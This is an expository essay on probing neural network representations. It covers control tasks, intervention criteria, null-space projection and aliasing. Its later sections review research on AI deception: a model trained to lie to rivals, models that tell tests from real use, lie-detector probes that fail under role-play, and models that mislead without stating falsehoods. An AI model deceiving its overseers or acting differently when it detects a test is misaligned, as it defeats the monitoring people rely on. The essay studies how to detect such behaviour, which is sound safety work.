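The information criterion is easy to satisfy. Each layer of a network can lose information about the input but can't add any, a fact known as the data processing inequality. If a probe can decode dogs from a late layer, a powerful enough probe could also decode them from an earlier layer or from the pixels. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Light on the retina determines which objects a person can see, but the retina doesn't recognise objects. The paper also describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, whose probes decoded a property inserted at random into half of the inputs.

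A probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled a past-tense verb. These labels have no grammatical pattern, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

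| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on the meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech. The ranking of ELMo's layers also depends on whether they are compared by accuracy or selectivity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe with both sets of labels.

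This explanation also means that accuracy on the control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, which is a weakness of the method. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into this problem with a new kind of probe. The probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones. That would have made it the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper therefore questions the assumption that activations can't help with a task whose labels are random.

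A good control has to test for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could have done well using position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the real probes scored an average of 0.28 higher than this control for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

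Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, discusses an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. Removing a property that probes could decode very accurately did not always affect the model's performance much.

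### How simple a probe should be

Many researchers prefer linear probes, which can compute less on their own. Others reply that a complex probe gives a better estimate of how much information the activations contain. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the question. A researcher who only wants to know whether the information is there has no reason to limit the probe, but one who wants to know whether later layers could use it should choose a probe that reads activations roughly as those layers do. Linear probes are often used for this purpose, but they are an imperfect substitute because almost every step from one layer of a language model to the next is nonlinear.

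Harding builds on this idea by treating probes as proxies for the downstream part of the network. That part has no component that outputs "dog: 0.9", so we can't look up how it reads *h*(*s*). Harding considers every successful probe that could plausibly resemble the downstream part's reading, given that part's architecture, and requires an intervention to have the intended effect on all of them. She doesn't settle exactly which probes belong in this set. In practice, a researcher would train several and treat them as a sample. On her account, control tasks are useful because they exclude probes that succeed by memorising, which is presumably not how the network reads its own activations. A very simple probe can still help find the layers where a property is easiest to read, even if the network reads it in a more complicated way.

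Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares a probe to a child on a scavenger hunt. If the child can follow the clues, an adult surely can too, but an adult may succeed where the child fails. Similarly, a simple probe's success is good evidence that a large network could use the information, but its failure is poor evidence that the network could not.

Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, on move sequences from the board game Othello. At first, only nonlinear probes could decode from its activations whether a square was black, white or empty. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and a linear probe worked. The network did have a linear code for the board, and the earlier linear probes had failed because the researchers' labels didn't match it.

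### Ablate, modify and correct

To illustrate her interventions, Harding imagines a mistake by BERT, a 2018 language model given extra training to judge whether sentences are grammatical. BERT labels the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher picks a layer, trains several probes for part of speech, and reads the activation *h*(*s*) for this sentence. Suppose all the probes give "waltzes" a probability of 0.8 of being a verb and 0.2 of being a noun.

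An ablate intervention makes the probes less certain. Harding measures their uncertainty by the entropy of their predictions, *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*))), which is 0.72 bits here. An intervention *a* qualifies if *H*(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > *H*(*g*(*h*(*s*))) for every probe *g*. Moving the predictions to 0.6 and 0.4 would be enough because it raises the entropy to 0.97 bits. The probes need not have been right, since the aim is only to reduce the information that the downstream part can read.

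The intervention must also meet a control condition, that the predictions of probes for every other property *Y* stay nearly the same. Harding measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*(*p*‖*q*), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. She uses another sentence to explain why this condition is needed, "The man with the children [MASK] at us", in which BERT correctly prefers "waves" to "wave" for the gap. Suppose an intervention removes BERT's information about which nouns are singular, and this preference disappears. That doesn't show that BERT used the information if the intervention also scrambled its information about which noun is the subject.

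A modify intervention moves the probes' outputs towards a distribution *q* that the researcher chooses. For every proxy, it must make *D*(*q*‖*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) smaller than *D*(*q*‖*g*(*h*(*s*))) and meet the same control condition. A correct intervention is a modify intervention in which *q* is the true distribution. For "waltzes", *q* gives "noun" a probability of 1, so the divergence starts at log₂(1/0.2), or about 2.3 bits. An intervention that raises the probes' probability for "noun" to 0.9 reduces the divergence to about 0.15 bits. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, *h*(*s*) had misrepresented "waltzes". If it doesn't, the researcher's explanation fails for that layer.

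The example also shows a problem with Harding's definition of use, which she applies to one input at a time. If BERT makes an error because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then the ablate intervention, which makes that representation less certain, should improve the output. By her definition, BERT would then not be using the information that causes its error. It seems better to test for use by measuring the average effect over the whole task, and to test for misrepresentation on single inputs.

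No experiment can check every proxy or control for every other property. Harding suggests controlling at least for the properties that appear in rival explanations, keeping the change to the activation small, and comparing its side effects with those of random changes of the same size. An activation can then represent a property to a greater or lesser degree, which she considers an advantage.

A researcher can attempt a modify intervention by patching, which means copying in the activation from a sentence that differs only in the relevant property. Outside simple cases, such sentences are hard to find. The researcher must also assume that the copied activation represents its own sentence correctly, which is part of what the experiment was supposed to establish.

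### Null-space projection and confounds

Iterative null-space projection, or INLP, is a popular way to remove a property. A researcher trains a linear probe for the property and projects every activation onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. The researcher then trains a new probe on the projected activations, projects again, and repeats the process until linear probes can no longer detect the property. Harding argues that INLP can fail both conditions for an ablate intervention, even though it looks like one.

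INLP fails the ablate condition if the downstream part can read the property nonlinearly. Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced the method, showed that a nonlinear probe could still recover the property after the projection.

INLP can fail the control condition even if every relevant probe is linear. In the earlier toy example, ablating the dog direction, (0.6, 0.8), changed the dog picture's activation from (5, 10) to (−1.6, 1.2). If a second probe reads fur along the direction (0.8, 0.6), the same change lowers the fur value from 10 to −0.56. If the network then stops answering "dog", it may have lost information about dogs, fur, or both. INLP can't separate the two because it computes the projection from the dog labels alone, with no constraint to preserve fur information.

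Harding says this interference can occur when the weights of the two probes share a direction, and that it must occur somewhere once there are more properties than dimensions. The toy example shows that it occurs whenever the directions are not perpendicular, so a network in superposition will have at least some of it. INLP is also stronger than necessary, because it leaves a linear probe maximally uncertain, while the ablate condition requires only more uncertainty than before. Harding still accepts INLP as coarse evidence of use.

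Her alternative is to adjust the activation gradually to bring the prediction of the probe for *Z* closer to its target, with a penalty whenever the probes for other properties change their predictions. The researcher sets the weight of each penalty. The penalties build the control condition into the search, but they protect only the properties that the researcher has thought of.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well several methods meet requirements much like Harding's. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They then tried to change BERT's representation of the subject's number without changing its representation of the other noun's number, and checked the results with separately trained probes. They trained these probes on sentences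 in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, so that the probes would not confuse the two properties.

Canby and colleagues call an intervention complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties alone. Hewitt and Liang use "selective" differently. If an intervention should make the subject plural and the probe afterwards gives "plural" a probability of 0.8, completeness is 0.8. If the probability from the probe for the other noun falls from 0.9 to 0.6, it has changed by 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. The intervention's reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, about 0.73 here.

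Every method Canby and colleagues tested traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that remove a property, including INLP, were far less reliable than methods that replace one value of it with another. This supports Harding's doubts about INLP, but the comparison is a little unfair to removal methods because Canby and colleagues require the probe to be evenly divided between the labels after a property is removed. An intervention could fall well short of that and still satisfy Harding's ablate condition. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same scores on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and reports perfect completeness for a new method, but an older method was more selective in one set of tests.

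### Yetman's objections

Yetman replaces Harding's criteria with four conditions that he considers jointly sufficient for representation. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances. The conditions do not mention a particular task or misrepresentation.

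He leaves out the task because he thinks content should explain behaviour more widely. Having a map of Toronto explains how somebody gets from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Meeting Harding's criteria shows only that a system represents a property for one task, and such a limited claim can't explain as wide a range of behaviour.

Harding can reply that a task may be as broad as we like. Othello-GPT's task of predicting legal moves covers an enormous number of games. Li and colleagues trained a version without a quarter of the possible games, and it still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time in tests that included the missing games. Nanda and colleagues found that changing a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board. A researcher can also repeat one intervention across several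 tasks. The general claim gains support if reducing information about dogs harms the dog network's answers to both "Which animal is this?" and "Could this animal guard a house?" If it harms only the first, the evidence justifies only a claim about that task. Yetman accepts that whether behaviour counts as robust depends on the task and environment, so the two accounts differ less than his objection suggests.

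He argues against the misrepresentation criterion on the grounds that accuracy alone doesn't explain success and inaccuracy alone doesn't explain failure. A driver with a perfect map will keep getting lost if she holds it the wrong way round and follows only half of its turns. A driver whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do well if he stays on them.

Both drivers are compatible with the criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map meets it because its side streets are wrong. Harding's experimental test would miss these errors, though, because correcting them wouldn't improve a journey on the highways. She can answer that the errors don't matter for that task, and that a task involving side streets would reveal them. The other driver has a perfect map but reads north as south. For Harding, what an activation represents depends on how the downstream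 part reads it, so turning the map round would count as a correction and should improve the driving. If the driver still ignored half the turns, the remaining mistakes would be due to the driver and not the map.

Dropping the criterion also makes the disjunction problem harder to deal with. The dog direction may carry usable information about dogs and also about "dogs or foxes", and Yetman's conditions don't settle which it represents. He deliberately leaves open how content is determined. Harding's test helps somewhat. Suppose the network answers "dog" to a picture of a fox. Changing the direction's reading from "dog" to "not dog" should improve the answer, but if the direction represents "dog or fox", its reading is already correct and needs no correction. The content "dog" therefore offers an explanation of the mistake that "dog or fox" doesn't, which is some reason to prefer it.

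### A parallel framework from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem with much less access to the system. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts evidence about what a brain response represents under four headings: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Its example is a response that seems to represent the ripeness of apples. If most red apples in an experiment are ripe and most green ones are not, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. The remedy is to include ripe green apples.

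Let *Z* be the property of interest, *Y* another property, and *r* the response. Sensitivity is *I*(*Z*;*r*)/*H*(*Z*), the share of the uncertainty about *Z* that *r* removes. Specificity is *I*(*Z*;*r*)/*H*(*r*), the share of the variation in *r* that *Z* explains. Invariance to *Y* is 1 − *I*(*Y*;*r*|*Z*)/*H*(*r*|*Z*), which equals 1 if *Y* makes no further difference to *r* once we know *Z*. Pohl and colleagues also measure sensitivity with *Y* held fixed, *I*(*Z*;*r*|*Y*)/*H*(*Z*|*Y*).

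These measures can separate two of the dog direction's rival contents. Suppose half the pictures show dogs, and 90% of the dogs and 10% of the other things are furry. One possible direction is high for all the furry pictures and no others. Another is high for 95% of dogs and 5% of other things, whether or not they are furry.

| Measure | Direction that follows fur | Direction that follows dogs |
|---|---|---|
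| Sensitivity to dogs | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Specificity to dogs | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity to dogs, with fur held fixed | 0 | 0.64 |
| Invariance to fur | 0 | 1 |

Judged by sensitivity alone, the fur direction would look like a mediocre dog detector. Holding fur fixed shows that the direction carries no further information about dogs, but this test works only if the researcher thought to label the pictures for fur. Pohl and colleagues warn that a decoder gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, so a higher score for dogs than for wolves may just mean that the wolf decoder was worse.

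Functionality means that later processes use the information. Correlations can't establish this, because a signal about ripeness may spill over into a brain area from a neighbouring one and affect nothing. Pohl and colleagues therefore give special weight to interventions. In a 1990 experiment, for example, Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons with a preferred direction of motion, which biased the reported motion towards that direction.

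Sensitivity corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and functionality corresponds to her use criterion. Invariance addresses the same worry as her control condition, but by varying the inputs instead of the activations. Researchers can vary both in an artificial network. Specificity has no counterpart in her criteria, but it is relevant to the debate about decodability. Later stages of visual processing can't be more sensitive to the objects in a scene than the retina is, but they tend to be more specific to them and more invariant to lighting or position. In a language model, specificity makes more sense for the projection onto one direction than for a whole activation, which varies with thousands of properties.

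The largest difference is that Pohl and colleagues, unlike Harding, have no test for whether a particular response was a misrepresentation. They allow for error, since someone bad at identifying trees may represent a tree as a beech when it isn't one, but in their measures such errors only lower sensitivity. They aim to organise the evidence for representation, not to define it. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how several disciplines use the concept, similarly advises computer scientists to accept that there are several notions of representation and specify which one they mean.

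Both frameworks require that one property can vary without the other. If every dog in the pictures is furry and nothing else is, knowing whether something is furry is enough to know whether it is a dog, and sensitivity with fur held fixed is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Harding accepts a similar limit for interventions. If two properties are correlated in the training data and no intervention can change one while preserving the other, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

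## When two properties coincide in a probe's training data

A researcher ties a probe to a property only through the labels in its training data, so the labels cannot settle which of two properties the probe tracks if the two coincide on every training example. Suppose a set of 1,000 pictures contains 500 dogs, all furry, and nothing else furry. If one researcher labels the pictures by whether they show a dog and another by whether they show something furry, their labels will be identical. The same fitting procedure will then give them the same weights, even if one reports a dog probe and the other a fur probe.

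Aliasing occurs when two candidate labels agree on every example in a probe's training data. It resembles the disjunction problem but concerns what a probe reads rather than what a network's states represent. If the network has one direction for dogs and another for fur, the probe will follow whichever separates the training pictures more easily, or a mixture of the two. New pictures from the same source won't reveal which, because the dogs in them are furry too. A few exceptions may not be enough either. If five of the 500 dogs are hairless, a probe that follows fur still labels 99.5% of the pictures correctly.

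### Truth probes and negated statements

A truth probe predicts from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Researchers hope to use such probes as lie detectors by checking whether the probe classifies the model's own answer as false. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". A probe that worked on affirmative statements could fail on negated ones.

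In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler traced this failure to two directions in the activations. True and false statements differ in the same way along the first direction whatever their grammar, but their order along the second reverses when the statements are negated. The activation is roughly *m* + τ*g* + τ*pq*, where *m* is an average, *g* is the general truth direction and *q* is the polarity-sensitive one. The factor τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity *p* is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one.

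Suppose a probe's weights give *w* · *g* = 1 and *w* · *q* = 2, and its constant cancels the average. "The sky is blue" scores 1 + 2 = 3 and "The sky is green" scores −3, so the probe classifies both correctly. But "The sky is not green" scores 1 − 2 = −1 and "The sky is not blue" scores +1, so it misclassifies both negated statements.

The product τ*p* is +1 exactly when the statement, with any "not" removed, is true. It therefore matches truth on affirmative statements and is the opposite on negated ones. Training on affirmative statements alone can't distinguish the two properties, but training on both kinds can. The repaired classifier in *Truth is Universal* did so and separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy.

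How badly a probe fails on negation may also depend on the language model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the model matters more than the probe. This fits the account above, since the failure depends on the relative sizes of *w* · *g* and *w* · *q*, which can vary between models.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests another property that can coincide with truth, the wording of the statements. It trains a classifier on the words alone, without activations, and compares it with truth probes that Marks and Tegmark had built for two sizes of Llama 2. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the wording classifier had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish translations, which is chance. The truth probes scored 0.96 and 0.99, so they must have used more than wording. Both the classifier and the probes did worse when trained on statements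 that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording classifier scored 0.00, presumably because a high first number goes with truth in the first set and falsehood in the second. The truth probes scored 0.07 for the smaller model and 0.55 for the larger one.

### A game with an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed that aliasing can make a truth probe score below chance on a model trained to deceive. Such a score therefore does not by itself show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. In the paper's game, the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite.

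The model has to answer in a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu recorded four labels for each trial: the true bit, the answer the task prescribes, whether the prescribed letter is the alphabetically earlier of the two, and the answer the model gives. If the flag is 1, the true bit is 1 whoever asks. Under the example code, the prescribed answer is 1, written K, if an ally asks and 0, written L, if a rival asks.

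| Pair of labels | Ally trials | Rival trials |
|---|---|---|
| True bit and prescribed answer | always agree | never agree |
| Prescribed answer and prescribed letter | agree about half the time | agree about half the time |
| Prescribed answer and model's answer | agree unless the model errs | agree unless the model errs |
| True bit and model's answer | agree unless the model errs | differ unless the model errs |

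The aliasing occurs in the first row. On ally trials the true bit matches the prescribed answer, so a probe fitted to one is also fitted to the other, just as a probe fitted to affirmative statements could follow either τ or τ*p*. Because the code changes, the probe can't be following the letter instead.

### Why the two scores sum to one

Most studies of these probes report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting a tie as one half. Suppose three trials with a true bit of 1 score 5, 4 and 1, and two trials with a true bit of 0 score 3 and 0. The trial with a 1 scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and 0 means an exactly reversed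 ranking.

Let *s*₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and *s*₀ the score of one whose true bit is 0. If we treat the ally-fitted probe as a truth probe, its AUROC on rival trials is

*A*(truth) = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀).

If we treat it as a probe for the prescribed answer, its scores stay the same, because it is the same probe. But the positive and negative examples change places, because the prescribed answer to a rival is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0. Hence

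*A*(prescribed) = P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + ½P(*s*₁ = *s*₀).

The two add up to P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + P(*s*₀ > *s*₁) + P(*s*₁ = *s*₀), which is 1 because exactly one of the three must happen. In the example, the values are 5/6 and 1/6. This follows from the labels alone, so it would hold for any model. If an ally-fitted truth probe scores 0.1 on rival trials, it scores 0.9 there as a probe for the prescribed answer.

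### What the probes found

Jayabahu used rewards for good play to train a Gemma-2-9B model until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, the probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true bit was still decodable even though the first probe's result seemed to show that it was gone.

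The mixed-fitted probe must use something in the activations besides the prescribed answer and the speaker's role. A linear probe that used only these two would have a single weight on the prescribed answer. That weight would have to be positive for ally trials, where the true bit rises with the prescribed answer, and negative for rival trials, where it falls.

Aliasing doesn't determine which property a probe will follow. In two other reward-trained models, a Llama-3.1-8B and a Mistral-7B, the ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival trials, so they mostly ranked trials by the truth. These models had learned to give every rival the same answer, which was false only about half the time. The prescribed answer to a rival was still the opposite of the true bit, so the labels were just as ambiguous as before. Even in the models where the last-layer probe was inverted, ally-fitted probes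 at earlier layers followed the truth.

It is also unclear whether the inverted probes follow the prescribed answer or the answer the model is about to give. The two differ only on trials where the model errs. Those trials could show which one the probes follow, but Jayabahu doesn't report that comparison.

In a further experiment, Jayabahu varied only the instructions, giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 different wordings of an instruction to deceive rivals. He fitted a probe on ally trials under one wording and applied it unchanged, or frozen, to the other 14. He also refitted a probe for each wording. The frozen probe never scored below 0.875 on rival trials, which suggests that none of the wordings inverted the model's representation of the truth, even though the refitted probes' scores ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Perfect accuracy on ally trials did not predict how a probe would score on rival trials.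 Under one wording, both probes were right on every held-out ally trial, but the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen one scored 0.986.

Frozen probes can do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu applied frozen mixed-fitted probes to a version of the game in which the model had to infer the bit, the score for the reward-trained Gemma model fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

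In the main comparison, the mixed-fitted probe had about 700 training examples and the ally-fitted probe about 350, and Jayabahu ran no comparison with equal numbers. The comparison therefore shows that the true bit is decodable, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

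The system prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be detecting a retained copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu replaced the bit with a comparison, such as between the numbers of items in two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, a mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying in the comparison version, but no model in that version reliably deceived rivals.

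The probe scores don't show whether the model uses the true bit. Jayabahu tried steering along the mixed-fitted direction, which made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful in the reward-trained Gemma model. But he added the same vector on every trial, which can't distinguish use of the true bit from a general push towards one answer.

### Evaluation awareness and the format of a prompt

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It matters because a model that recognises tests could behave well in them and differently elsewhere. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages. But benchmark questions are often multiple-choice and users' messages rarely are, so a probe could separate the two by format alone.

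Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two separately. She took questions from standard benchmarks and user messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and matched their lengths. She had another model rewrite the messages as benchmark questions. For tests in a casual form, she used the opening lines of dialogues from the MuTual benchmark. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

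| Prompts | Probe trained on the first and third kinds | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe responded to the messages' format. Rewriting the messages in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe's output, so it was not responding to formality.

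The second probe is harder to interpret. Devbunova concludes that it learned the context, but both kinds of deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and neither kind of evaluation prompt did. In this data, having the subject matter of a ShareGPT message therefore coincides with coming from ordinary use. Opening lines from MuTual are also poor examples of test prompts, as Devbunova partly acknowledges, because a line of everyday dialogue need not contain any sign that somebody is testing the model.

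Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked the models themselves to identify tests. Across 37 open models, the best AUROC was 0.714 on ordinary transcripts and 0.622 on Devbunova's prompts, where some models that had done well on the transcripts fell to about chance. When they reworded questions about whether a model was under its developers' oversight, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Nayan and colleagues infer that the models represent the distinction independently of format. The probe results are evidence against reliance on superficial cues, but the rewording preserved each question's meaning, so the probes could still have followed any difference in content between the two groups.

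Another way to exclude format is to build the probe from prompts that share the same format. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They took the average difference in activations between the prompts in each pair as the probe's direction. At its best layer in each of six models, the direction distinguished users' messages from prompts in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7.

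These pairs give the probe little chance to learn benchmark format, but it could instead learn whether it is reading a conversation with a human, since a real user is human and an AI evaluator is not. The test also compares ordinary messages with benchmark prompts, which differ in many ways besides their purpose. On individual prompts, the probe's score had almost no relation to whether the model mentioned being tested. This is only weak evidence against the probe, because the models hardly ever mentioned being tested.

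### Lie detectors and role-play

When a language model plays a flat-earther, it may state falsehoods because the role requires them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether lie detectors would still classify these statements as false. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, each of which answered questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a Party member from *1984*. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This standard does not settle whether a direction that follows it amounts to a belief.

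In the original responses, every false answer came with a character's system prompt and every true answer with the assistant's. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the prompt. To remove this aliasing, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers under the character's prompt. They also built three tests in which truth runs against a competing property:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
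- **Persona belief:** the model plays somebody who privately believes a falsehood, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the model must answer in square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" as the sum of 7 and 6.

The table gives AUROCs for four probes on Llama 3.3 70B. A high value means that the probe ranks true answers above false ones.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
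|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and negated statements, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first probe includes the correction for negation, and it handled the characters well. But it scored wrong answers in the requested format higher than right answers in another format, so separating truth from polarity had not separated truth from compliance with the requested format. Seven of the eight older probes in the study scored below chance on this test. The eighth scored 0.956, but it was completely inverted on persona belief.

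The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt instructs the model to answer incorrectly, which makes the false answer both compliant and more likely. Its perfect scores on those two tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 under a shared character prompt is better evidence, because its training data include no such characters.

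A probe can pass all three tests and still fail on other data. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three but only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt. Some other property must have caused this failure, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know which.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar inversion when a model falsely denied knowing how to do something hazardous. In Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most probes had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19, including one that separates truth from polarity. A new probe trained on part of the same dataset scored about 0.95 on the rest, so the two kinds of response were easy to distinguish. One possible explanation is that safety training encourages such denials, which would make them resemble honest answers in the older probes' training data.

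A lie detector can also identify falsehoods correctly and still miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) points out that the approach relies on the assumption that deception and lying always occur together, and reports that some models could reliably mislead without saying anything false. If a probe is trained only on deceptive lies and honest truths, its training data contains no examples that separate deception from falsehood.

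### Falsehood and impossibility

Some false statements describe something possible, such as a green sky, and others describe something impossible, such as a square circle. If all the false statements in a training set describe impossible things, a truth probe may detect impossibility or oddness instead of truth.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, studied how Gemma 3 4B processes contradictions and paradoxes. The study used 17 cases, each with a standard statement, three rewordings and a coherent control. For example, the control for a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle was a square drawn inside a circle. A linear probe separated coherent from incoherent statements in held-out cases with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (chance was 0.5). Classifiers that used the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54.

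This rules out simple cues from wording, but every coherent statement was a control, and every incoherent one was a standard statement or a rewording of one. Lee acknowledges that coherence therefore coincided with the statement's role in the experiment. The set also had no category for ordinary false statements, so the experiment can't show whether the model represents impossibility separately from falsehood.

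### Why the list of competitors is never complete

These studies share a procedure. The researcher lists the properties that coincide with the intended one in the training data, then builds inputs in which they no longer coincide. Testing the probe on those inputs shows which property it tracks there. If it tracks the wrong one, the researcher can add similar inputs to the training data and refit the probe, but must then test it on new inputs.

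A researcher cannot show that a list of the properties that fit a probe's training labels is complete. Suppose there are *N* possible inputs and the researcher has labelled *n* of them. There are 2^(*N*−*n*) ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the rest, and each gives a property that agrees with the intended one on all the labelled data. With 30 possible inputs and 20 labels, there are 1,024 such properties. Each new label halves the number, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to label them all.

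Most of these properties are arbitrary, and it's reasonable to ignore any that no network would plausibly compute. But deciding what is plausible requires knowing which properties are easy for this network to represent, which is part of what probes are supposed to discover. Some of those properties may have no name in any human language. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that its probes may have learned something merely correlated with truth, and notes that its more difficult statements were also longer.

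Truth is especially hard to separate from what the labellers believe to be true. When people label statements as true or false, the two properties coincide on every example unless a statement is mislabelled. The labellers can't knowingly include a mislabelled statement, because once they recognise the error they no longer believe the label. They could use questions that they once got wrong and now know the answers to, but the new labels would still match their current beliefs. Von Klinski and colleagues built a similar overlap into their data by discarding every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so no example separates the truth from what the assistant normally says.

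A researcher can therefore support a comparative claim, such as that a probe follows truth rather than polarity or compliance on a certain range of inputs. The evidence for calling it a truth probe without qualification is limited by which alternatives researchers have thought to test.

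## What the label on a sparse feature claims

A researcher chooses a probe's label before training it. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, so somebody has to name them afterwards by looking at what they respond to. This leads to the same ambiguity that aliasing causes in a probe's training data. A name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" can also mean that the feature responds to the bridge, that it responds to nothing else, or that it makes the model write about the bridge.

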